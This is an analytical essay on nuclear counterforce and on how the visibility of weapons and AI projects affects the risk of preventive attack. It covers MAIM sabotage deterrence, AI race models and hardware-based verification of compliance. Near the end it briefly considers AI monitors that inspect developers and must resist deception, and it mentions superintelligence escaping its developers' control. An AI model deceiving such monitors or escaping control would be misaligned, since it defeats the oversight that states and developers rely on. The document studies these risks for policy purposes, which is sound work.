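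Soviet displays could mislead even trained observers. According to Holmes, the strategist Edward Luttwak observed that Soviet warships looked more powerful than superior American ships because they carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, while the American ships kept their missiles inside the hull. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American officers counted 28 of the new Bison bombers, and Air Force analysts inferred that about twice as many existed. Some analysts later wondered whether the same planes had flown past twice, though nobody has confirmed it.

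Evidence the Soviets had not put on display for foreigners was more useful. CIA economists studied the numbers on the bombers' tails and found sequences such as 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but never 15 to 19. They concluded that the factory was building planes in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed ten. For missiles, the equivalent clues were radar and radio signals from test flights, satellite photographs and Penkovskiy's documents. By the summer of 1958, CIA scientists had noticed that the Soviets had fired only six intercontinental missiles, and none for some time. But the pause could have meant that the programme was in trouble or that the next missile was nearly ready, so the CIA kept its high forecast.

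Some misleading impressions were accidental. The United States also looked weaker than it was, because its public launch failures drew attention away from several missiles that were succeeding. This helped convince Americans that they were behind.

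## Why visibility can invite a first strike in nuclear strategy

By late 1961 American officials knew how few missiles the Soviet Union had and where they were. Knowing the locations was more dangerous than knowing the number, because a government that knows where an enemy's weapons are may be able to destroy them before the enemy can fire. Research on nuclear first strikes is therefore largely about finding weapons. Finding most of them may not be enough, because the enemy could retaliate with the rest.

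Under nuclear deterrence, a state holds back from attacking because it expects the victim to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Enough of the victim's weapons must therefore be able to survive the attack, which strategists call survivability. They call an attack on the weapons themselves, rather than on cities, counterforce. Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017) quotes a saying among strategists: "Killing people is good, killing weapons is bad." Neither side gains by striking first if each can destroy the other's cities whatever happens, but a side that can destroy the other's weapons might gain by doing so.

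### Hardening, concealment and numbers

States have protected their weapons in three ways, according to Keir Lieber and Daryl Press in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017). They harden them, for instance in reinforced silos. They conceal them, including by moving them around. And they build large, varied forces, so that some weapons will survive even if many don't. Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles have undermined hardening, better sensors have undermined concealment, and cuts in arsenals since the Cold War have undermined the protection that large forces provided.

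A silo can't move, so it relies on being hard to destroy. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying one. Better navigation and guidance have raised that to about 90%, or 80% in Inside Science's account of the same research. At 9%, an attacker would have needed 25 warheads per silo to have a 90% chance of destroying it, even if the warheads hadn't interfered with each other. In practice, a warhead that misses can destroy or deflect the ones arriving behind it, as Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88*. Modern warheads may fail in flight but should rarely miss, so an attacker can send two to each silo and raise its chance from 90% to 99%. Accurate warheads can also be less powerful and explode high enough to cause little fallout. Ludvik thinks the lower death toll would make a first strike more tempting in a crisis.

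Once hardening fails, a weapon is safe only if the enemy doesn't know where it is. During the 1991 Gulf War the United States flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed success. Lieber and Press argue that radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data processing have since made weapons much harder to hide.

Lieber and Press use North Korea as their main example. They mapped its road network and estimated how much of it modern sensors could watch, to show how exposed its mobile missiles had become. Heavy launchers need suitable roads, so an attacker searching for them can ignore most of the country. But as Ludvik points out, Lieber and Press admit in a footnote that the results don't carry over directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China.

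Even in North Korea, watching the roads would not reveal a launcher parked in a tunnel. *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* (Bowers and Hiim, 2021) reports that the country has thousands of hardened underground shelters. South Korean lawmakers have suggested that North Korea has as many as 200 launchers and more than 1,000 missiles. An attacker would probably have to destroy all the missiles, because it would struggle to tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a "Juche-Oriented" Nuclear Triad?* (2026) still judges the launchers "highly survivable once dispersed to the field". The road analysis is good evidence that a small country's launchers are in danger while moving, but not that anyone could find them all.

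### How the United States tracked moving weapons

In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Green argue that analysts have repeatedly underestimated the United States' ability to find enemy nuclear forces. They write that most strategists at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s assumed the United States could not locate Soviet bomber bases. The Air Force already had much of the information it needed, partly because it had interviewed more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists. In 1960 Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew this, called the Soviet bombers "sitting ducks" because their crews needed six to eight hours just to load them.

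Submarines were easier to follow than most analysts believed. Sound can travel hundreds of miles through one layer of the deep ocean, which let American microphones on the seabed detect Soviet submarines passing between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. The microphones gave only a rough position, but a quiet American submarine could then find the Soviet one and sometimes trail it for its entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided with Soviet submarines they were trailing at least three times.

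Soviet submarines became harder to track once they withdrew to waters near home, where American listening equipment worked less well. Moscow had a spy ring inside the US Navy, and Soviet behaviour suggests that Moscow took the threat to its submarines seriously. In this case, information about American capabilities may have helped the weaker side protect its weapons.

Mobile missiles required different methods. In 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed its SS-25 road-mobile missile, the Reagan administration ordered the military to find a way to attack such targets, with the goal of being able to destroy at least 50–75% of them. Each launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, and their radio messages could reveal its location. If analysts had already worked out which site a code referred to, they could find a launcher by intercepting a report that it had arrived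 there. The SS-25 also weighed more than 100 tons, which limited where it could go.

An attacker might not need a mobile launcher's exact position, because it could bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads. It would have to do so before the launcher left the area. An American analysis in 1988 found that better procedures could cut the time needed to retarget ten missiles to just under 12 minutes.

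The evidence on submarines is fairly strong, but most records of the hunt for mobile missiles are still secret. Long and Green infer some success from censored histories and second-hand reports, and they take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked. They are more convincing when they object to using the Scud hunt as evidence that mobile missiles can't be found. The Americans had not mapped Iraq's launch sites before the war, Iraqi crews avoided radio by using telephone lines and couriers, and pilots with conventional bombs needed each launcher's exact location.

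Long and Green conclude that nuclear superiority depends far more on the ability to find, track and surprise an opponent's nuclear forces than on the number of weapons each side has.

### Why the last few weapons matter

Suppose a state has 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the rest. The attacker should expect to miss five, and its chance of destroying all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If its chance against each launcher rises to 99%, its chance of destroying them all is about 60%.

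| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors out of 50 | Chance that none of 50 survives | Chance that none of 200 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95.1% | 81.9% |

Raising the chance of destroying each launcher from 50% to 90% leaves an average of 20 fewer launchers to retaliate, but the attacker still has almost no hope of escaping retaliation altogether. The odds of escaping it become substantial only in the last few percentage points. The table also illustrates why Lieber and Press worry about arms reductions. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, cutting a force from 200 launchers to 50 raises the chance of losing all of them from 13% to 60%.

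In a real attack, strikes on different launchers would tend to succeed or fail together rather than independently. An attacker that had broken a code used by every launcher might find all 50 nine times out of ten and none the tenth time. Each launcher would still have a 90% chance of being destroyed, but there would also be a 90% chance of losing the whole force at once. A weakness that all the launchers share is therefore much more dangerous than it would appear from the average success rate.

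Missile defence can also make partial visibility more useful to an attacker. If each launcher has a 90% chance of being destroyed, each survivor fires one missile, and the attacker's defence stops 80% of those missiles, then each launcher has only a 2% chance of landing a warhead. The chance that none of the 50 lands one is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, up from 0.5% without the defence. But no country has a defence that works this well against a large attack, and decoys are usually cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them.

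The value of a partly successful strike is a political question as well as a technical one. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and national security, described two views in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Most academic strategists think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, since the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. The American government has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. The Cold War goal of destroying 50–75% of Soviet mobile missiles makes sense only if limiting damage is worthwhile. Partial success is harder to value when the enemy has submarines, because a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads.

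Knowing how many weapons an enemy has, or how good they are, can still add to the danger if it helps an attacker to find them or to know when it has found them all. An attacker that has found 50 launchers needs to know whether there is a fifty-first. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the American Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the navy could do "a body count" of Soviet submarines and knew exactly where they were. China parades its launchers through Beijing, and Winter-Levy suggests that photographs of them could help train software to recognise launchers from above. But an attacker that knew only the number and quality of an enemy's weapons, and not their locations, could not disarm it.

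### What an exposed state does

A state that fears for its weapons usually tries to make them harder to find or destroy. Bowers and Hiim describe this in Korea. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it is trying to threaten the North's nuclear force with conventional ones. Its "Kill Chain" would detect missiles about to launch and destroy them first. Planned spending on this and related capabilities rose from $7.1 billion for 2016–20 to $27.9 billion for 2020–24. Meanwhile, North Korea has tested launching several missiles at once, along different paths and from mobile launchers. A senior American general said in 2020 that the North was building new missiles "as fast as anybody on the planet".

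Bowers and Hiim expect South Korea to struggle in this competition, because nuclear missiles are easier and cheaper to develop than the conventional systems meant to stop them. North Korea's build-up is also a response to the United States, as well as to Seoul.

Other responses increase the chance that someone will use a nuclear weapon. An exposed state may keep its forces on higher alert, or plan to fire as soon as it detects incoming missiles, before it knows whether the warning is real. It may also let officers in the field launch without orders, in case an attack cuts them off from their leaders. That makes retaliation more certain, but also makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. States have been reluctant to delegate launch authority. Long and Green found no evidence that even Pakistan, which faces strong pressure to do so, had delegated it.

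In a crisis, exposure also gives a state a reason to fire first. Suppose the state loses 80 units if it fires first and nothing if peace holds. If its weapons would survive an attack, it might also lose about 80 by being hit first, so it should fire first only if it is certain that an attack is coming. But if exposure raises the loss from being hit first to 100, firing first is better whenever the state thinks an attack is more than 80% likely. If that loss is 160, the threshold falls to 50%. The state might then start a war over a false alarm that it could have ignored if its weapons were secure.

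There is also less time to check an alarm. South Korea's original plan allowed 30 minutes between detecting launch preparations and destroying the launcher. By 2018, according to another American general, North Korea could launch in about 12 minutes. Bowers and Hiim think that North Korean leaders who expected to lose everything might attack the South at once, while holding back their longest-range missiles to deter the United States from retaliating.

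Precautions can provoke the attack they are meant to prevent. Launchers are easier to destroy at their bases than after they have dispersed, so a state may send them out when a crisis begins. Long and Green warn that a rival watching them leave would see its chance to destroy them disappearing. It might also see the dispersal as preparation for an attack.

History suggests that leaders need more than an opportunity before they launch a first strike. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. Ludvik adds that great powers have since considered attacks to disarm smaller nuclear states during crises, but none of those crises ended in one. Alliances, moral norms, geography and the target's conventional forces all helped prevent such attacks.

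Exposure may even make the weaker side more cautious. Bowers and Hiim think South Korea's threat could deter the North even though an attack would probably fail, because the North can't be sure of that. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI and International Security* that knowledge can also make the stronger side either less or more likely to attack. A state may attack out of fear if it knows little about its rival, or because it expects to win if it knows a lot.

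### Whether AI could find the rest

Governments already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine. AI could search this material much faster and combine faint clues from many sensors. The dispute is over whether that would be enough to find almost all of an enemy's weapons at once when the enemy is trying to prevent it.

Submarines are probably the hardest nuclear forces to detect. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined technologies that might reveal them, including quantum sensors, satellites, AI and advanced acoustics. He found that only using AI to process passive sonar, the sound picked up by underwater microphones, improves detection. The improvement is gradual, and he considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) likewise judges that hunting American missile submarines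 would require enormous spending and have a highly uncertain outcome.

Physics explains much of why submarines are hard to find, according to Winter-Levy. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Submarines are getting quieter while the oceans get noisier. A country can also hide its submarines by jamming sensors or playing recordings of submarines to create false targets.

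Asia Times reports much bolder expectations, including a forecast that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s and Chinese claims that AI could reduce a submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, replied that a detection system this capable would need many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on the sounds of particular submarines. If ten submarines each had an independent 5% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would still be 40%.

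Mobile missiles are more exposed, but protecting them can be cheap. MacDonald, in *Hide and Seek* (2021), simulated radar satellites tracking launchers and found that the system would need 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. Even then, inexpensive countermeasures could defeat it. Lalwani mentions decoy vehicles that look and behave like launchers, and netting over roads. Li Bin, a Chinese arms control specialist, agrees in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* that simple countermeasures could disrupt radar tracking, but he does not think that China's missiles would be certain to survive an attack by the huge American arsenal.

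The strongest disagreement comes from people who expect one country to gain a large lead in AI. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming strike has been impractical mainly because of its cost. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford large numbers of radar satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors, while its rival still paid the old prices. $10 million interceptors are a poor defence against $1 million missiles, but at $100,000 each they would cost far less than the missiles.

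Pimpale's figures make a tenfold saving look difficult. At his two example launch companies, research and administration account for 49–69% of spending. If AI made that work free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, so the rest of the saving would have to come from production. Pimpale expects production to become cheaper too, because engineers do part of that work. But cheaper satellites would still not detect objects under netting, and Sanchez's findings are evidence against Pimpale's hope that satellites would detect submarines.

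Faster science is a more serious challenge to the sceptics. Pruet and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, before the last of America's planned new missile submarines goes on its first patrol, the field would have made as much progress as in a century of research at the old rate. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows how much any prediction about "the coming decades" depends on the speed of research. Sanchez's conclusions about known technologies are therefore more reliable than his timescale.

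Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could leave one side's weapons vulnerable for a time, if its rival got better at finding them faster than it could adapt. They think doubt would still restrain leaders. Nobody can rehearse a strike on every enemy submarine and launcher, and a president who was told that an AI system had found all of China's weapons might reasonably not believe it.

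The threatened side might not notice such a period. It could see a rival filling the ocean with sensors, but not a sudden improvement in the software that analyzes data the rival already has. Unaware of the improvement, it would have no reason to add decoys or change how its launchers move. Revealing the improvement would give it a chance to hide its weapons better, as Soviet spies may have done for their country's submarines, but might also lead it to put those weapons on higher alert.

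## Whether visible AI projects become targets, and how to inspect without exposing

A government that can't find an enemy's last few missiles has a strong reason not to attack. AI projects have less of this protection, because the biggest data centres are easy to locate and can't be used to retaliate. Whether a rival would attack a data centre depends largely on what it believes is happening inside and how soon it expects the work to succeed.

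A preventive attack is one a state makes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe modelled such attacks in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In their model, one state can try to build a nuclear weapon while another gets imperfect information about its progress. The second state's decision whether to attack depends more on how soon it thinks the weapon will be finished than on whether a programme exists.

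An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the watching state would lose 100 units if a rival's programme succeeded, and 40 if it attacked to prevent that. Delaying the attack by a month is worth 2 units, because talks might succeed or the programme might fail by itself. But if the programme succeeds during that month, the state loses 100 instead of 40. Waiting is better as long as the chance of success within the month is below about 3%. That chance is roughly 0.8% for a programme expected to take ten years and 8% for one expected to take a year. The state would know about both programmes but attack only the faster one.

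Evidence about a rival's progress can therefore prevent an attack if it shows the rival is years from success, or provoke one if it shows the rival is close. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race. It considers such a war particularly plausible if the leader cannot credibly promise not to use AI to dominate others, a commitment problem that is Fearon's second route to war.

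States do attack unfinished programmes. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point to recent Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear facilities. They also write that a state that wants a bomb may hedge if detection is good, building up its abilities within a legal civilian programme, or work in secret if detection is poor. If detection suddenly improves, a state working in secret could pause or abandon its programme, or it could sprint for the bomb. A government that expected a rival to discover its secret AI project would face a similar choice.

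### Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

The best-known plan for managing this danger is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, because the rival could use it to overpower everyone else or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would sabotage the project first, and the expectation of sabotage would deter states from trying.

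The sabotage could escalate from covertly corrupting a training run to cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, describes the underlying argument as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop rivals from racing. MAIM is also a set of recommendations. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whatever anyone proposes. They want states to discuss red lines, agree on verification and make the steps of escalation clear, so that there are fewer surprises if states act on that temptation.

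MAIM requires states to see enough of each other's AI development to know when a rival has crossed a red line. Its proponents say this visibility would also protect harmless projects, since an attacker could tell dangerous projects from data centres that serve ordinary customers.

By reducing false alarms, inspections can keep harmless data centres from becoming targets. Suppose a state watches 50 foreign data centres, one of which is running a dangerous project. Its analysts have a 90% chance of spotting that one and a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others. They should expect 0.9 correct alarms and 2.45 false ones, so only 27% of alarms would be correct. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, the expected number of false alarms would fall to 0.245, and 79% of alarms would be correct.

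In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out conditions for such a standoff to be stable. States must be able to detect and sabotage each other's progress within the breakout time, the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If detection takes two months and a response takes one, a breakout time of six months leaves a three-month margin, but with a breakout time of two months, sabotage would come too late. Countries could widen the margin by allowing more monitoring, or by dismantling data centres and chip factories so that a breakout would take longer.

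Their conditions imply that AI projects would need enough security to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing their models, but little enough that rival governments could spy on and sabotage them. Barnett and Scher raise this as a research question and do not recommend that companies leave their systems open. This level of security would be hard to arrange, since a skilled criminal group may be able to exploit the same weaknesses as a government, and a government that gets in to watch can also steal. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high and prefer an international halt to dangerous AI development.

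### Objections to MAIM, and the replies

Some objections concern the red line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, points out that AI speeds up AI research gradually. A country could keep taking small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack, until it reached full automation. A foreign government would also struggle to see those steps. METR needed confidential evidence from inside Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and a rival state could get such evidence only by agreement or by spying.

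MAIM's proponents say the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis replies that this is circular if nobody can tell when to carry out the threat without those inspections. He suggests an earlier red line that is easier to monitor, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has not said exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. They also say most projections put months to years between automated research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Spying might provide the initial information and so remove the circularity. But the power-grid example doesn't settle the problem, because a government would notice at once if its grid went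 down but might not notice that a rival had automated its research.

Jason Ross Arnold's main concern in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is that states will misjudge their rivals' AI progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when the chips were only for a national cloud service. It might also miss a breakthrough that needed few chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American officials and developers with R1, a model that cost much less to build than its American rivals, partly because of better algorithms. Arnold adds that the spying needed to check a rival's progress could also be used to copy its work. A state that feared an attack would then have one more reason to hide its work, and might spread false information to look weaker.

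Even an accurate attack might not stop a project. If someone corrupts a training run, the developer can go back to an earlier saved version. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, sabotage between the United States and China slowed development but never stopped it. The threat of delay seems too weak to deter a state that thinks it is competing for permanent dominance.

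Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage doesn't have to stop a determined rival to be useful. The threat could push the rival towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection that might otherwise have gone into research. This is a reasonable case for some benefit, but it is weaker than claiming that no state would dare to try. The added protection also makes the next attack harder. A state that can no longer sabotage a project quietly may have to choose between doing nothing and bombing it.

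The most serious criticism of MAIM is that it could start the war it is meant to prevent. Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), make this case in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Each would watch the other with near paranoia for a moment of danger it could not reliably identify, in what they call "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that expected an attack would also want to finish its AI project quickly, since success might let it block the attack.

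Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is partly true, because poor information could lead to an attack under any policy. But a public promise to attack could make each side more suspicious, and whether it does more good than harm depends on how well each side can observe the other.

Mazarr would instead have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while making their own harder to destroy. They could hide, disperse and fortify data centres and keep backups. He thinks AI will advance in many uneven steps, so neither side will face a single moment when it must strike or lose. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concentrates on reassurance, arguing that rivals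 might not start a war if the United States could make them somewhat more confident that it would not use superior AI to trample them.

Resilience and visibility conflict, though. Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding parts of its own. If China did the same, each would know less about the other, and a hidden data centre could look like a secret bid for dominance. His approach works best if progress is gradual enough that neither side has to fear what it can't see. Hiding would be much more dangerous if one side could gain a decisive advantage within months.

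A treaty could combine inspection with the threat of force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts rules for "Protective Actions" against a state that tries to build superintelligence. Narrowly targeted airstrikes would be a last resort if diplomacy failed. According to its notes, stating the threat openly makes the incentives clearer and allows the treaty to limit when states may use force. An attack would then require evidence of a violation, which gives an innocent state a good reason to welcome inspectors.

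### How a data centre differs from a missile

A frontier AI project is harder to hide than a submarine or a mobile missile. It currently needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that the data centres housing it are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. A capable government would therefore learn little from a published address that it couldn't find out itself, but it may learn much more from published details of what the machines are doing or when a project will be ready. Projects could become easier to hide if dangerous AI came to need less computing power. Barnett and Scher caution that other countries might get no warning if a small amount of extra training could turn an existing model into a dangerous one.

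Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are much easier to hide than the machines because they are a file that a developer can copy to many places. If there were 20 copies and an attacker had an independent 90% chance of destroying each, it would have only about a 12% chance of destroying them all. An attacker that destroyed the data centre would probably have to assume that the model still existed.

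But a surviving copy needs chips to run on, so partial destruction achieves more against AI than against missiles. A country that loses 90% of its missiles may still be able to destroy several enemy cities. If a developer loses 90% of its chips, a training run that would have taken three months takes two and a half years. The attacker gains that time without having to find every data centre, which makes an attack more tempting than a nuclear first strike would be.

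An attack on an American or Chinese AI project would leave the victim's nuclear missiles and submarines untouched, so the nuclear argument applies only in part. Visibility may expose the project to attack, but the country could still retaliate by other means, and fear of that should restrain the attacker. This protection is weaker for a country without nuclear weapons, and weaker for any country against sabotage that nobody can trace. It could also disappear if the project produced AI that could defeat the rival's nuclear forces, which is what a preventive attacker would fear.

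### A race to deploy first

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses the phrase "no second strike" in another sense. Tan models a race between two states to deploy AGI, in which the loser has no second strike because the winner's AI dominates it completely. Neither state can attack the other's project in the model, so it is not directly about sabotage, but it shows how the fear of being too late might make a state act against its own interests.

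Suppose a state's AGI works with probability π and is then worth *V* to whoever deployed it, while the loser gets nothing. If it fails, both states suffer a disaster that costs each of them *D*. Deployment costs *I*. The two possible payoffs are

deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)*D*.

The disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever π*V* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is. With π = 0.5, *V* = 100, *I* = 10 and *D* = 300, the state expects −110 if it deploys and −150 if its rival does, so it would deploy, although it expects to be worse off than if nobody did. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, it runs from *V* = 20 to *V* = 320.

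In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state with a secure second-strike capability can expect to survive if it waits. Its payoff from waiting is about zero, so the disaster *D* no longer cancels out when the state compares waiting with striking first. A larger *D* therefore makes a first strike less attractive.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the state does not. Tan defends this by saying that the race is already under way. But suppose the state thinks there is only a probability *q* that its rival will deploy, and that waiting costs nothing if the rival waits too. The state then does better to deploy first only if

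*q* > 1 − (π*V* − *I*) / ((1 − π)*D*).

In the example, *q* must exceed 73%. If the disaster is ten times worse, *q* must exceed 97%. A larger disaster restrains a state that has some doubt about whether its rival will go ahead. If each state expects the other to wait, both can wait. Tan cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that likewise finds stable cooperation when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first.

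Transparency would affect *q*. Tan expects, without deriving it formally, that reliable monitoring will calm the race while it shows that a rival is far from being able to deploy, since the leader then has time to finish its safety work. Near the end of the race, a state may learn from the same monitoring that its rival is about to succeed, and may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the benefits, so that losing is less frightening. If the loser received a quarter of the prize, the lowest *V* at which a state would rush to deploy would double. If the two shared the prize equally, neither would have any reason to rush.

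The model also assumes at first that both states' systems are equally safe. If a state thinks its own system is safer, it has more reason to deploy first the worse a disaster would be. If it puts its own chance of success at 50% and its rival's at 40%, a disaster that would do 300 units of harm adds 30 units to the value of deploying first. Trustworthy evidence that the rival was just as careful would remove this motive.

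The example leaves out sabotage, which could change the state's choice. If the state could reliably stop its rival's project at a loss of 30, it would prefer that to deploying its own unsafe system and losing 110. Even if sabotage failed half the time, the expected loss would be 30 + 0.5 × 150 = 105, still slightly less than 110. A state that learns its rival is nearly ready may therefore attack where Tan's model predicts a sprint. The figure of 30 is an assumption, however, and retaliation could make the loss far larger.

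### Showing enough to prove compliance

Any agreement to limit AI would need a way to check that each side was keeping to it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the need for monitoring has prevented most arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. They find evidence of this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, great-power competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

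Suppose a state has 100 military sites, and a banned weapon might be at any one of them. Inspectors who visit 90 have a 90% chance of finding it. But if the state thinks that revealing more than 30 sites would let an enemy plan a disarming attack, it will allow no more than 30 visits, which gives the inspectors only a 30% chance. If the other side insists on 90%, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would honor one. Promising to behave better doesn't change this, so they need an inspection method that either takes fewer visits to find the weapon or reveals less on each visit.

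An AI inspector might need to know whether a data centre had carried out a training run above an agreed size. An attacker would want to know about its power supply, its network defences and where the developer keeps its backups. A competitor would want the weights and algorithms. Because these are different facts, inspectors have some room to verify compliance without exposing much else. An ordinary inspection could still reveal all of them, because someone who walks through a building and reads its computer records learns more than whether a training run exceeded the limit.

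How much exposure is acceptable depends on the strategy. MAIM relies on each side being able to sabotage the other, so information that helps an attacker may even support deterrence. Under Mazarr's approach, the same information would undermine the protection meant to keep both sides calm. Under either approach, each side has reason to keep its weights and algorithms secret, since a rival that copied them would catch up and might become more dangerous.

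### Checks that reveal a single fact

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that would each have a small "guarantee processor" inside an enclosure that protects it against tampering. The processor would produce verifiable claims about what the chip had done or would be able to do. For example, the other government could learn only that the chip had taken no part in a training run above the agreed limit, without receiving the model's weights or the developer's code.

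A chip's signed statement is only as trustworthy as the people who designed and made the chip. Aarne and Petrie therefore consider having rival blocs design the chip's security together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors' results differed, so neither bloc could falsify a result alone. They suggest this duplication might raise the extra cost of a chip from, say, 5% to 10%.

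Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart and testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a state had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The chance would be 95% if it had tampered with 3,000, but only 1% if it had tampered with ten. Random testing is therefore useful against a state that wants to train a large model in secret, because that would take many chips. It offers little protection against theft, because a single compromised device may be enough to extract a finished model.

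These chips would hide designs and weights better than they would hide locations. To make sure nobody was building a secret cluster from ordinary chips, an international body would need a register of chip factories, relevant chips and relevant data centres. Registering today's large data centres would reveal little, but registration would be a bigger concession for a state that had followed Mazarr's advice and dispersed or hidden its facilities.

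The hardware that proves compliance could also create a new weakness. Some designs would let a chip operate only while it had a valid licence. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc built the guarantee processors for another, it might insert a flaw that let it restrict the other's chips. It could then disable the other's AI industry without a physical attack.

Other checks would need no special processor. A developer could keep a full record of a training run and give inspectors only its hash, a short string computed from the record that reveals practically nothing about its contents. If a dispute arose later, inspectors could examine the record in a sealed facility and recompute the hash, which would be different if the record had been altered. They could also repeat randomly chosen parts of the training to see whether the results matched. If 5% of the record were false, repeating 60 parts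 would catch at least one false part about 95% of the time. These checks would test whether the record was accurate, but not whether the developer had declared every run.

An AI system might also do the inspecting. Barnett and Scher suggest using AI monitors for surveillance in general, then wiping their memories. Such a monitor could read a developer's code and report only whether the developer had broken a rule. Both sides would have to trust the monitor, including its ability to resist deception by the developer.

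None of this was a working international system in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja called the early work on verification promising, while Arnold objected to relying on AI-assisted tools that did not yet exist and might arrive too late. Aarne and Petrie think states could expand a basic hardware scheme relatively quickly, using existing security technology, but high assurance would take longer. Commercial chips already have some of the necessary features, but their makers designed them to resist attackers less determined than a national intelligence agency. Software and chip logic are easier to check than the physical enclosure, which might need a new design. States would also have to track the powerful chips already in use, which have no guarantee processor.

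## Publishing evaluation results and demonstrations

Developers and outside testers publish results about AI models almost every week. These results show that the leading American companies are very close to each other, and that Chinese models are a few months behind them in general ability and further behind in hacking. It is harder to tell whether publishing results makes anyone less careful. The best-documented case of a company loosening its safety reviews followed the launch of a popular product rather than the release of a test score, and at least one alarming test result has led a developer to pause some of its work.

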